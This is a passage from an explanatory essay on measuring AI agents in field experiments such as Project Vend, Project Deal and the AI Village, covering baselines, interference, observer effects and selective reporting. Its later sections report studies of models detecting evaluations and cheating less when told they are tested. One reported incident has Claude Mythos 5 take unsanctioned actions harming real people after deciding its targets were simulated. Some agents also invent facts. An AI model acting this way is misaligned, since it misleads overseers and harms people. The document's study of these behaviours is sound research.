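A team with only one site can switch back to the earlier model. If the café did worse again under Gemini and then improved again under GPT, publicity would be a much less likely explanation for the difference. But Gemini would start with GPT's notes and suppliers, customers would remember what they had learned, and the earlier model might no longer be available. Staff would also have to accept some bad weeks for the comparison.

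### Difference-in-differences with two shops

A difference-in-differences estimate takes the change at a shop that got the upgrade and subtracts the change at a shop that didn't. Suppose two shops start with the same model, and Shop A gets a new one after ten weeks. Their average weekly profits over the ten weeks before and after are:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop A, new model | −$50 | $90 | +$140 |
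| Shop B, old model | −$20 | $60 | +$80 |
| Difference between the changes | | | $60 |

The new model's estimated effect is $60 a week, which is Shop A's $140 gain minus the $80 that Shop B gained without the model. Comparing Shop A only with its own past would attribute the full $140 to the model.

The main assumption is parallel trends, meaning that without the upgrade, Shop A would also have gained $80. This is more plausible, but not certain, if the two shops' results rose and fell together before the upgrade. The comparison also requires that nothing else changed at only one of the shops and that the upgrade at Shop A didn't affect Shop B. Two vending machines in the same office would probably violate the last condition, because a better offer at one takes customers from the other.

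Whether trends are parallel also depends on the scale. If Shop A's weekly sales rise from $400 to $600 and Shop B's from $200 to $300, the estimated effect is $100 a week, but it is zero in percentage terms because both shops grew by half. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results.

Even if all of this holds, two shops give weak evidence. A broken fridge or a new competitor next door can affect one shop's profit but not the other's. If such events give each shop's change in average profit a standard deviation of $50, the difference between two independent shops' changes has a standard deviation of about $71, more than the estimated effect of $60. With ten shops in each group, the standard deviation of the difference between the group averages falls to about $22. Collecting more weeks of data from the same two shops helps much less, because a new competitor may stay for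 the whole study. Two shops also can't show whether $50 is the right figure, because there is only one change to observe in each group.

Random assignment doesn't remove this limit. If a coin flip decides which of the two shops gets an upgrade that does nothing, the chosen shop will still improve more half the time. If two of Project Vend's four machines are chosen at random for such an upgrade, the chance that those two improve most is one in six. Upgrading all four at different times, in random order, gives stronger evidence, because the chance that the actual order fits the profits best by luck is only one in 24.

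### Would a frozen study be out of date?

A team that keeps its agent unchanged for a year will publish results about a model that few people still use. Its agent may also keep making mistakes that a new tool would have fixed quickly. Project Vend's changes made sense for a team that wanted to find out whether an AI could run the shop at all, because one profitable configuration is enough to show that it can.

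Constantly updating the system during a study doesn't produce a study of the newest model. A year's average over five configurations doesn't describe any one of them, and the latest may have run for only three weeks. To measure what an upgrade changes, researchers can freeze the system for blocks of perhaps eight weeks, update it between blocks on dates set in advance, and keep one old copy running throughout if they have the resources. The old copy will become obsolete, but its only purpose is to show what would have happened without the upgrades.

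## Baselines and the attribution of results

A shop's profit means little without something to compare it with. A baseline is the result of a comparison case, such as a person, a simple program or doing nothing. An ablation is a comparison run with one component removed or replaced, such as running the same shop without one of its agents. A control condition lacks the change under study but is otherwise as similar as possible.

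The right comparison depends on the question.

| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Did the agent add anything? | The agent against a person, a simple program or doing nothing |
| Did this model matter? | Two models in the same scaffold |
| Did this component matter? | The same agent with and without the component |

Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. For example, a strong model can run a shop better than a weak one even though both do worse than a short script.

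Collecting more data doesn't make up for a missing comparison. In one AI Village goal, agents had to design and run an experiment on people. They recruited 39 participants in 30 hours but forgot to include the experimental condition, according to AI Digest's *Research Robots*.

### Project Deal

Project Deal, the marketplace for Anthropic employees, has the strongest design of the recurring cases. Claude interviewed each of the 69 participants for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, their prices and how their agent should negotiate. Each agent had these answers in its prompt and $100 to spend. Software then looped through the agents at random in a Slack channel, where they could list an item, make an offer or close a deal, and people could not step in.

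In two of the four copies of this market, Anthropic ran every agent on Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time. In the two mixed markets, each participant had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants rated the results of all four markets before they learned which one was real or how the markets differed. The real one was an all-Opus market. Its 186 deals were worth just over $4,000, and participants then exchanged the goods.

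Because models were assigned at random, people with more desirable belongings were no more likely to get Opus. Anthropic also compared each person's results across the two mixed markets if they had Opus in one and Haiku in the other, since they brought the same items and instructions to both. For prices, it compared sales of the same item across markets. Each p-value below is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the model made no difference, and the approximate intervals are calculated from the p-values.

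| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 | 0.8 to 3.3 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 points | 0.057 | −0.2 to 13.5 points |
| Price received as seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 | $0.26 to $5.10 |
| Price paid as buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 | −$4.42 to −$0.48 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | +0.22 | 0.378 | −0.3 to 0.7 |

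The average price was $20.05, so the price effects are about 12 to 13% of that. Among the 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, once through each model, Opus got $3.64 more on average than Haiku (p = 0.011). Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

Participants rated deals by the two models as almost equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 is perfectly fair. Of 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results (p = 0.345). Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. But that split is compatible with anywhere from 41% to 78% of such people preferring Opus, so the sample is too small to rule out that many of them noticed.

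Telling an agent to negotiate aggressively had no statistically significant effect either. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews. Adjusting for this reduced the effect to about $1 (p = 0.275). Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more (p = 0.778).

Anthropic infers that the model mattered much more than the instructions. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the model's effect, because participants chose their own instructions, and those who chose differently may have differed in other ways. The estimated increases in the chance of making a sale are also close, at 5.2 percentage points for aggressive instructions and 6.6 for Opus. The interval for aggressive instructions runs from about −8 to 18 points.

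### Testing the Project Deal result

Comparing averages after random assignment works best if one person's model doesn't affect another person's results. In a market it does, an effect statisticians call interference. An Opus agent that buys a lamp leaves one fewer for everyone else. Suppose each person would make five deals if everyone used Haiku, and switching half of them to Opus moves one deal from each Haiku user to an Opus user. Opus users then make six deals and Haiku users four. The difference of two is close to Anthropic's estimate, but the total number of deals hasn't changed, and giving everyone Opus might not increase it either.

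Interference can be large in real marketplaces. Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, tested a higher host fee on Airbnb. When they assigned the fee listing by listing, it appeared to reduce bookings by 0.345 per listing. But some guests who avoided the affected listings presumably booked unaffected ones, which made the gap between the groups larger than the true loss. In another part of the site, they assigned the fee to whole clusters of similar listings, so that more of a listing's close competitors had the same fee. The estimated loss was about 20% smaller. They also cite earlier marketplace studies that reported overstatements of up to 100%.

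In Project Deal, any extra money an Opus seller gets for an item comes from the buyer. Opus sellers raised prices by an estimated $2.68 and Opus buyers lowered them by an estimated $2.45, so if everyone switched from Haiku to Opus, average prices would rise by only about 23 cents. The study is therefore good evidence that a stronger model gives its user an advantage over others, but poor evidence that people benefit more when everyone uses one.

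No market used only Haiku, so Anthropic can't compare all-Haiku markets with all-Opus ones. Adding all-Haiku markets would be fairly cheap because only one market has to involve a physical exchange. Running ten all-Haiku and ten all-Opus markets, and counting each market as one observation, would largely solve this problem.

Interference also makes the p-values less reliable, because the calculations treat participants or sellers as independent even though every deal involves two people. A safer test would randomly reshuffle the record of who had which model thousands of times and count how often the reshuffled difference was at least as large as the real one. This test would still be valid, because if the model made no difference to anyone, it couldn't have caused interference.

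The study had only two mixed markets, which limits what it shows about the size of the advantage. Adjusting for differences between the two barely changed the estimate for deals, from 2.07 to 2.11. But an early bargain can shape many later ones, and two markets are too few to estimate how much the advantage usually varies from one market to another. Both markets also had the same people and goods, so the second provided less new information than a market with 69 new participants would have.

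The price estimates use only completed sales, which are a selected sample, so comparing them can favour an agent that earns less. Suppose the best offer for an item is $10 half the time and $30 the other half. An agent that accepts every offer gets an average price of $20 and earns $20 per listing. An agent that rejects $10 offers gets an average price of $30, but it sells only half its items and earns $15 per listing.

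That exact scenario is unlikely here, because Opus seems to have sold at least as large a share of its items as Haiku. But Anthropic acknowledges that the estimated price effect could be too high if Opus agents found better opportunities. Counting every listed item would avoid the problem. A sold item would score its price minus the seller's minimum, and an unsold item would score zero.

The estimate for deals doesn't depend on completed prices, but more deals are not always better for the user. In the real market, for example, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had.

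Anthropic's write-up also contains ten main p-values, and making that many comparisons raises the risk that some are significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, giving 0.005, and only the difference in deals meets it. The correction is rather strict here because the three price comparisons overlap and all favour Opus. The price advantage is probably real, but its exact size is less reliable than the difference in deals. If Anthropic had named one main comparison in advance, that comparison would not have needed the correction.

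The participants were volunteers from one AI company, which makes the result harder to apply to strangers who are spending their own money and have no reason to be nice to each other. This doesn't bias the comparison between Opus and Haiku within the study. Only 52 of the 69 people finished the survey, and the others may have been less happy with their deals.

Project Deal also doesn't show that the agents did better than their owners would have, because no owners bargained for themselves. In the survey, 46% of respondents said they would pay for such a service, which is encouraging but doesn't show how well the owners would have done without agents.

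### A manager with fewer discounts and more refunds

In the second phase of Project Vend, the shopkeeper Claudius got a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash. One aim was to stop Claudius from giving so much away. Anthropic reports that after Seymour arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But Seymour also tripled the number of refunds and doubled that of store credits. It denied over a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many.

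These percentages don't show whether Seymour saved money. Let D, G, R and C be the amounts that the shop previously gave up through discounts, gifts, refunds and credits. If the average size of each stayed the same, the change in the total is

2R + C − 0.8D − 0.5G.

With $500 in discounts and $100 in each of the others, the shop gives up $150 less than before. With $200 in discounts, $200 in refunds and $100 in each of the other two, it gives up $290 more.

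Even dollar amounts would not isolate Seymour's effect. The shop was expanding to new locations, and if sales triple at the same refund rate, refunds triple as well. Anthropic also changed models, prompts and tools during the same phase. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite Seymour, partly because Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. That judgment is reasonable, but nobody ran the shop without Seymour under otherwise equal conditions.

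Such an ablation could have randomized individual requests, with a coin flip deciding whether Seymour reviewed each one or Claudius acted alone. Anthropic's figures imply at least 900 requests. If about half of requests normally end in a concession and the requests are independent, 450 in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about nine percentage points. The outcome would need to include refunds and credits as well as discounts, since Seymour tended to swap one for another.

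Removing Seymour also removes the second look at each decision, so a further group could have Claudius review its own answers. If that worked just as well, the benefit would come from the review rather than from having a manager. Another group could use a fixed rule, such as Seymour's instruction not to set prices below a 50% margin, which code can enforce more reliably than a language model can.

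Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a more controlled test of hierarchy. Groups of agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game. Some groups were told only to form teams, some were assigned roles, and some had a chief executive agent that gave the others their assignments. The choice of prompt made little difference, and all the games were bad. This is weak evidence that hierarchy doesn't help, because a modest benefit would be hard to see when every group fails.

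### Comparing one agent with a group

The benefit of having several agents work on a goal is also uncertain in the AI Village. AI Digest ran a few experiments in which a single agent pursued one of the Village's goals, and Tekofsky reports that it was typically about as effective as the whole group. With 11 agents running by the end of 2025, that suggests a lot of duplicated work. A general impression from a few experiments can make a large group advantage unlikely on those goals, but it can't rule out a modest one.

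The return was poor partly because agents can waste each other's time. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, all four agents spent two hours a day for four days searching for a contact list that o3 had invented, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. The search took about 32 hours of agent time. A Claude agent working alone might have spent its share of that time promoting the event, so its results in the group may understate what it could do by itself.

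Sharing information can also raise scores. In a contest to play the most games, agents announced which games they were beating, and others copied them and scored higher than they would have alone. When AI Digest repeated the contest without shared chat, agents stuck with whichever game they found first. This ablation explains the copiers' higher scores much better than watching the original contest could. The copiers' scores therefore partly measure how well other agents chose games.

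A comparison between one agent and a group is fair only if both have similar resources and the same task. Anthropic had 45 agents using Claude Mythos Preview coordinate a search for security flaws in 15 software projects. The group found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, while independent agents found 21 with 6.5 million, so the group found about three times as many per token. But the independent agents were limited to the core code, where the group made roughly half of its discoveries. Anthropic judged the two methods comparable per token within the core code. Much of the apparent advantage of coordination came from letting the group search in more places.

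### When model and scaffold effects interact

AI Digest also tested whether its scaffold was limiting the models. It added a second Claude Opus 4.5 to the Village that ran in a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Binksmith writes that the staff noticed no major difference over four months and concludes that the Village's scaffold probably wasn't seriously limiting the models.

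The staff's comparison is useful evidence against a huge difference between the scaffolds, but it relied on general impressions of one agent in each. The two agents also shared a Village, so either could benefit from the other's work. The result applies only to Opus 4.5, and a scaffold that suits one model can hamper another. Gemini agents, for example, needed extra reminders to look up a button's coordinates before clicking and to use only one tool at a time.

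When the effect of a model depends on its scaffold, the two interact. The following invented weekly profits for a shop show how.

| | Basic scaffold | Better scaffold | Effect of the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | −$100 | −$60 | +$40 |
| Newer model | −$40 | $120 | +$160 |
| Effect of the model | +$60 | +$180 | |

The better scaffold adds $40 with the older model and $160 with the newer one, perhaps because only the newer model can use a browser well. The interaction is the difference between those effects, or $120.

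If the owner changes both the model and the scaffold, profit rises by $220, from −$100 to $120. The model appears to account for $60 of that increase if it is changed first, but $180 if the scaffold is changed first. Both figures are valid, and no experiment can identify a single correct share for the model. A team that has seen only the results before and after both changes, as in Project Vend, can't calculate either figure.

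Testing all four combinations makes it possible to estimate the interaction, but less precisely than the model's average effect. If each combination gets the same number of runs and the results are equally variable, the interaction has twice the standard error, so matching the average effect's precision takes four times as many runs.

Project Deal varied the model but not the scaffold, so its estimates are also specific to the scaffold it used. Giving both models a tool to look up second-hand prices might have helped Haiku catch up somewhat with Opus, or left it further behind if only Opus used the tool well.

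### Baselines for a shop, a fundraiser and a trading agent

To find out whether an agent adds anything, researchers need a baseline that fits its job.

| | Person | Simple program | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | An experienced manager with the same budget and staff | Reorder whatever sells and charge cost plus a fixed markup | Keep the shop closed and pay the rent |
| Fundraiser | A volunteer with the same audience and hours | Post the donation link once a day | Put up a donation page and never promote it |
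| Marketplace agent | The owners trade for themselves | Match buyers' and sellers' stated prices and split the difference | The owners keep their belongings and money |

The most revealing baseline for a fundraiser is what would have been raised if the agents had done nothing. If people already watching the AI Village in 2026 would have given $400 through a plain donation link, the agents added only $110 of the $510 that Tekofsky reports.

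For Project Deal, a simple program would be a more informative baseline than doing nothing, because any deal that both owners wanted is better than no deal. The interviews had already collected asking prices and what people would pay, so a short program could have proposed trades without any negotiation. An agent that trades shares needs a different passive baseline, such as buying and holding an index fund, because otherwise gains from a rising market can look like skill.

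Researchers can use a low and a high baseline together. In one simulation, Anthropic tested whether models notice that one of four sources is lying. It compared their decisions with those of a program that trusts everyone and of an ideal one that perfectly identifies the liar. An agent's position between two such baselines is

(agent − low baseline) / (high baseline − low baseline).

If a simple reordering program makes $200 a month, an experienced manager makes $1,000, and the agent makes $400, the agent has covered a quarter of the gap between the program and the manager.

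In a fair human baseline, the person has the same goal, starting money, suppliers and outside help as the agent, and researchers score both the same way. The person should also have relevant experience and a trial period, because developers usually refine an agent's scaffold before the main run. Paying the person partly by results helps, since a volunteer with nothing at stake may stop trying. Researchers need to test several people to learn how much human results vary.

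Comparing an agent with a human manager over equal hours can lead to a different result than comparing them at equal cost. If the manager costs $30 an hour and the agent costs $60 a day to run, an equal-cost comparison gives the manager two hours a day. Equal cost suits an owner deciding whom to put in charge, while equal hours are better for comparing skill.

A human baseline also depends on what the person knows. Owners trading for themselves would know, for example, that they already had a snowboard, and that advantage should count if the question is whether to delegate at all. To compare negotiating skill, researchers should instead give a hired negotiator the same interview transcript that the agent received.

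People may also bargain differently with a machine than with a person. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had people bargain in real time with either another person or a GPT-based agent. In a further condition, the agent's earnings could affect another participant, which helps separate reactions to a machine from reactions to no person gaining from its success. Comparisons of negotiators need similar care, because if buyers know which seller is an AI, a difference in price may come from the buyers' attitudes as well as the sellers' skill.

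## Unusual customers, audiences and agents that suspect a test

An agent's results depend on the people it deals with, and in open-ended field experiments those people are often unusual. If they differ from the people the agent would ordinarily meet, the study has counterparty bias. They may also act differently because they know they are dealing with an AI experiment (an observer effect), and the agent may act differently because it suspects a test (evaluation awareness).

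Solving one of these problems doesn't solve the others. A commuter who has never heard of Anthropic may still haggle with an AI shopkeeper for fun, and the shopkeeper may still suspect that the commuter is a tester.

### Staff, reporters and fans

Project Vend's customers were Anthropic employees, and many of them treated the shop as a game. During the vote on a name for Claudius's new manager, one employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius eventually announced that a staff member called Mihir was the actual chief executive. Other employees tried to buy gold bars below market value or got Claudius to end every message with an emoji of their choice. Ordinary office workers would probably do less of this, so the staff made Claudius look worse at making a profit and resisting manipulation.

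Anthropic's staff also made the agent look better at attracting demand. The company opened shops in New York and London because employees there felt left out, and the most popular custom product was a stress ball with Anthropic's name on it. An office with no interest in AI might have ignored the shop.

The *Wall Street Journal* installation was designed to make the agent look worse. Anthropic noticed that its own staff were testing Claudius less, so it handed control to the newspaper's reporters and let them attack the set-ups from both phases in an environment the company didn't control. The reporters found creative ways to get free stock. They also had a professional reason to welcome failures, since an agent that gives stock away makes a better story than one that sells it at a reasonable profit.

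Results from adversarial customers are good evidence that determined people can persuade the agent to give up its stock, though they are of little use for estimating losses in an ordinary week. The results may even understate this risk, because a professional fraudster would have more practice and more to gain.

In the AI Village, the bias mostly favours the agents. After the organisers closed the chat to viewers, the agents sold $200 of merchandise, and Claude Opus 4.5's blog gained 98 subscribers in a week. Tekofsky calls the later achievements almost fully autonomous but adds that Village viewers were often the audience and customers. People who watch AI agents for entertainment are much more likely than strangers to donate to an agent's fundraiser, buy its T-shirt or subscribe to its blog.

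Strangers were less charmed. When the agents chose to send unsolicited thank-you emails as "acts of kindness", some recipients experienced them as spam.

A friendly audience distorts agents' totals more than it distorts comparisons between agents that share that audience. In the merchandise contest, Claude Opus 4 made $126 and its competitors made about $40 each. All of these figures would probably have been lower if the customers had been strangers, but Opus 4 may well have won anyway, unless viewers bought from it because it was their favourite.

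### Novelty and observer effects

Anthropic's staff had tested Claudius for many months by the time their interest faded. The company says that having an AI-run business in the office had become surprisingly normal. Interest faded unevenly. Staff stopped pressing for discounts largely when they moved on to other tricks, so profit could recover while the agent was still easy to fool in other ways.

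Bringing in the reporters made the experiment novel again. Without them, the last months of data would have made Claudius look more robust than it was, because fewer people were trying to make it fail.

Publicity has a similar effect on sales, because curious visitors come early and rarely become regulars. This probably explains much of the drop in customers at the Stockholm café.

Even a fast-fading novelty can dominate a short study. Suppose a café would normally have 10 customers a day, and publicity brings another 60 on opening day, a number that halves every 30 days. The number of customers on day t is

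10 + 60 × 2^(−t/30).

The average over the first month is about 53 visitors a day, more than five times the normal rate. The extra visitors don't fall to one a day until day 177. A three-month study would end while publicity was still bringing in almost as many people as would have come without it.

Observer effects can also persist after the novelty wears off. Project Deal's volunteers knew throughout that their colleagues were studying the trades, which may have kept the volunteers polite.

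### The economists' classification

In 2004, the economists Glenn Harrison and John List classified field experiments by who takes part, how realistic the goods, task and setting are, and whether participants know they are in an experiment. Their classification is now standard in economics.

| Type | Participants | Goods and task | Do they know? | Agent studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional laboratory experiment | Usually students | Abstract | Yes | None of the recurring cases |
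| Artefactual field experiment | People from the group of interest | Abstract | Yes | None of the recurring cases |
| Framed field experiment | People from the group of interest | Real | Yes | Project Vend, the newsroom, Project Deal, the Village's viewers |
| Natural field experiment | The same, in their ordinary surroundings | Real | No | Apple's reviewers in CRUX #1, apparently; some strangers the Village's agents emailed |

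Several of these studies had no controlled comparison, so the table describes only the people in them. The table still shows that having real customers isn't enough to make a study natural. Project Vend had real customers and real money, but everyone knew Claudius was an AI. A shop like Andon Market fits two rows, because some customers come to see the AI and others just walk in.

Experiments with agents need to record separately whether the people the agent deals with know about the experiment, a question Harrison and List had no reason to ask about the shopkeeper. In CRUX #1, the agent knew about the test, but the reviewers apparently didn't. In the Village, viewers know that the project is real, while some agents have reasoned as if it weren't.

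### Agents that suspect a test

Gemini 3 Pro reasoned in the Village that "It's Day 274, December 31st, 2025 in this simulation". The date was correct, but the Village was not a simulation, since Gemini's emails and web pages could reach real people. Tekofsky reports that agents from late 2025 more often assumed they were in training or an evaluation, whereas earlier agents occasionally mistook themselves for humans.

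Suspicion has become very common in formal tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on 2 December 2026. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, the institute found that in 96% of the episodes of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. That figure covers every episode in which the model considered the question, whether or not it concluded that it was being tested. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning.

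Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models also show evaluation awareness, which rose from almost none to nearly the American level within months.

Models can distinguish tests from real use fairly well when asked. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models transcripts of both kinds. The chance that a model rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. But in a separate comparison using real coding sessions, about half of the answers from six models wrongly called the session a test, although a question that mentions evaluation may itself encourage that answer. Running an experiment in a real shop therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will believe the shop is real.

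It is less clear how much suspicion changes behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits, in which an investigator used tools that read a model's internal states. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, these readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness made the choices better or worse.

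Experiments that change what the model is told give more direct evidence. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat, and added one line saying it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. These results come from one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

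OpenAI found the opposite bias. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' responses to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling the models that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but a correct description of what it tested improved their results substantially, and an incorrect one made them worse.

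The two findings may be compatible. Peralice's added line mentioned agent behaviour as well as a benchmark, which gave a clue to the test's purpose. An agent may behave better than usual if it guesses the purpose correctly and worse if it guesses wrongly. For example, it may push past a warning because it thinks the test measures persistence.

Agents that suspect a test can also do serious harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an evaluation in which Claude Mythos 5, with internet access and its cyber safeguards off, took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reproduced the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often acted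 against people in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Its belief that it was in a simulation may therefore sometimes have been more an excuse than a cause, and removing that belief might not have prevented the harm.

### Does awareness spoil findings about ability?

Kapoor and colleagues told the agent in CRUX #1 that it was being evaluated. They did so partly because hiding this from capable models is increasingly infeasible, and future agents may come across published descriptions of the CRUX experiments. They also argued that awareness of a test is mainly a problem for studies of alignment, where a model may behave strategically under observation. If an agent succeeds at a task, it can do that task, whether or not it knew about the test.

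That argument is sound for the main result, because an agent can't get an app into the App Store just by knowing that it is being watched. The argument is weaker for other kinds of result, as the table shows.

| What an aware agent did | What it is still good evidence for | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | The ability | It exploited the test, for instance by finding an answer key |
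| Failed | Much less, because it may not have tried its best | It underperformed deliberately, or avoided asking for help it needed |
| Behaved well | That it can behave well | It would behave differently if it thought nobody was checking |
| Behaved badly | That it can behave badly, and probably some tendency to | It misread the purpose of the test, or thought nobody could get hurt |

CRUX #1 was relatively safe from the first of these problems because Apple judged the result and there was no answer key to find. But ability and tendency are hard to separate in a ten-day run. The number of interventions, which Kapoor and colleagues used as their secondary measure, partly reflects the agent's tendency to ask for help. The invented phone number is also a finding about tendency.

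The agent knew that it was being evaluated and that unnecessary requests were penalized. If Hsu and Arnesen's result carries over, knowing about the penalty probably mattered more than knowing about the evaluation. Researchers could tell an agent that it is being tested without telling it what they score, but the agent may then guess badly and, for example, struggle alone with a CAPTCHA.

Test awareness is also a bigger problem for studies of how agents ordinarily run a shop than for demonstrations that they can run one. Keeping prices above cost for a month requires both ability and a steady disposition to refuse polite requests for discounts. Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's problems came from its training to be helpful.

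### Remedies and their costs

The most direct way to reduce the bias from unusual customers is to recruit ordinary ones. At a vending machine in a hospital lobby, for example, customers would mostly want a drink. But strangers find flaws more slowly than Anthropic's engineers did, and they are less likely to forgive a wrong order or to stop the agent from signing an illegal contract for onions. Paying people to shop there doesn't help much, because paid participants know they are being studied.

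**Recording how people heard of the study** takes almost no effort. A shop can ask customers after the sale, so the question doesn't affect the purchase. A fundraiser can avoid asking by posting one donation link on the project's own site and another elsewhere. The AI Village could then report donations from viewers and strangers separately. Some people will have heard of the project in both places, and others won't answer.

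Hiding the fact that an agent is an AI reduces observer effects, but it is often unlawful or unethical. The EU's AI Act generally requires that people know when they are interacting with an AI system unless this is obvious, and customers may have good reasons not to want to haggle with software. In a milder design, researchers tell everyone that either a person or an AI sets the prices, switch between the two in random weeks, and reveal the schedule afterwards. This requires a human manager for half the weeks and staff who keep the schedule secret, and it works only if customers don't negotiate with the manager directly.

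**A long running-in period** lets novelty fade before the measurements begin. In the café example above, waiting for the extra visitors to fall to one a day would take almost six months and cost about $30,000 in rent, at $5,000 a month. By then the model may be out of date, and the agent will have months of notes from dealing with unusual customers. Resetting its memory would remove those notes, but also what it had learned about running the café.

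To measure the effect of evaluation awareness, researchers could make many copies of the agent's history at an important decision and add a line about a test to a random half of them. They would need about 34 copies per group for an 80% chance of detecting a change as large as Fable 5.2's, and about 2,400 per group for one as small as Fable 5.1's. The copies can't be allowed to email real people, so even those without the added line may suspect a test. In the live run, researchers can at least tell the agent truthfully that its customers and their money are real.

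### Reweighting the customers

Researchers who know how customers heard of an AI-run shop can use reweighting to correct for having too many of one kind. They calculate the average result for each group, then combine the averages using each group's share of the population of interest. Those shares could come from a survey of how customers found a similar shop without an AI.

| How customers came | Number in the study | Average profit per customer | Share in an ordinary shop |
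|---|---|---|---|
| Through news or social media | 150 | $6 | 10% |
| Walked past | 50 | $2 | 90% |

The plain average profit per customer is (150 × $6 + 50 × $2) / 200 = $5. The reweighted average is 0.1 × $6 + 0.9 × $2 = $2.40, so the unusual mix of customers more than doubled the apparent profit per customer.

The correction makes the estimate less precise because it relies heavily on the 50 people who walked past. If profit has a standard deviation of $8 in both groups and customers are independent, the 95% interval widens from about ±$1.10 to about ±$2. The 200 customers then give about as precise an estimate as 61 from the right population would. With only five passers-by, the interval would be wider than ±$6, and with none, reweighting would be impossible.

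Reweighting also assumes that the passers-by in the study behave like those at an ordinary shop. That assumption fails if they notice the AI once they are inside and start asking it for free crisps. Reweighting also corrects only the profit per customer. The number of customers would still include the 150 who came because of the publicity, so multiplying $2.40 by 200 would not give the profit of an ordinary shop.

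## Selective reporting and the use of anecdotes

Besides having unusual customers, a field experiment usually reaches its readers as an unusual sample of events, because somebody chose which ones to describe.

An anecdote is an episode that an author reports without explaining how they chose it. In a case study, the author describes an episode or run in detail and explains how they chose it and what they chose it from. A selective report omits results because of what they were and gives readers the impression that nothing important is missing.

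One event can appear in all three forms. Suppose an agent sells a $40 lamp for $4 and prices its other 999 sales sensibly.

| Form | What the author writes | What readers learn about the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Anecdote | "On day 12, the agent sold a $40 lamp for $4." | Nothing |
| Case study | "In its worst pricing error in 1,000 sales, the agent sold a $40 lamp for $4. The log shows why." | The lamp was the extreme case |
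| Selective report | "The agent was bad at pricing. For example, it sold a $40 lamp for $4." | Something false, that the lamp was typical |

An accurate number can mislead when it is reported alone. Seymour Cash, the manager in Project Vend, refused lenient treatment over a hundred times, which sounds strict, but those refusals were only about 11% of its decisions on whether to grant it. Anthropic avoided this problem by reporting the approvals too.

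### How Project Vend's stories changed in the retelling

The best-known story from Project Vend is that Claudius sold tungsten cubes at a loss. Anthropic's summary of the first phase, written six months later, mentions the cubes in half a sentence, alongside the shop's overall loss and an "identity crisis" in which Claudius claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. The summary omits how many cubes and other items Claudius sold, so a reader can't tell what share of its sales were cubes.

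In the second phase, the merchandise agent Clothius made a profit on some types of cube. This became much easier once Andon Labs bought a laser etcher and could engrave the cubes in-house. The later result is much less entertaining than the original story, but it matters to anyone who cites the cubes as evidence that AI agents can't price things.

Accounts of the *Wall Street Journal* test left out more of its context. Anthropic had invited the newspaper's reporters to attack the shop. Futurism's headline was that the AI "Goes Bankrupt After Ordering PlayStation 5 and Live Fish", and Saporiti's *Andon Market, the shop run by an artificial intelligence* introduced the later shop as a new attempt after the failure of the "socialist" vending machine. Someone who read only those lines would learn that an AI had failed at running a vending machine, without learning that its customers were trying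 to make it fail.

Careful researchers lose details too. Anthropic wrote that weeks with a negative profit margin were "largely eliminated". Kapoor and colleagues described this as "positive profit each week" in the essay version of their paper.

### Four filters

Most episodes pass through four filters before the public hears about them.

Organisations choose which of their studies to publish. This choice doesn't always hide failures, since Anthropic published an account of a shop that lost money. A shop that broke even might have been less likely to get a write-up.

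The team running an experiment decides which attempts to report. Kapoor and colleagues disclosed their two dry runs, but readers would not have known about them otherwise.

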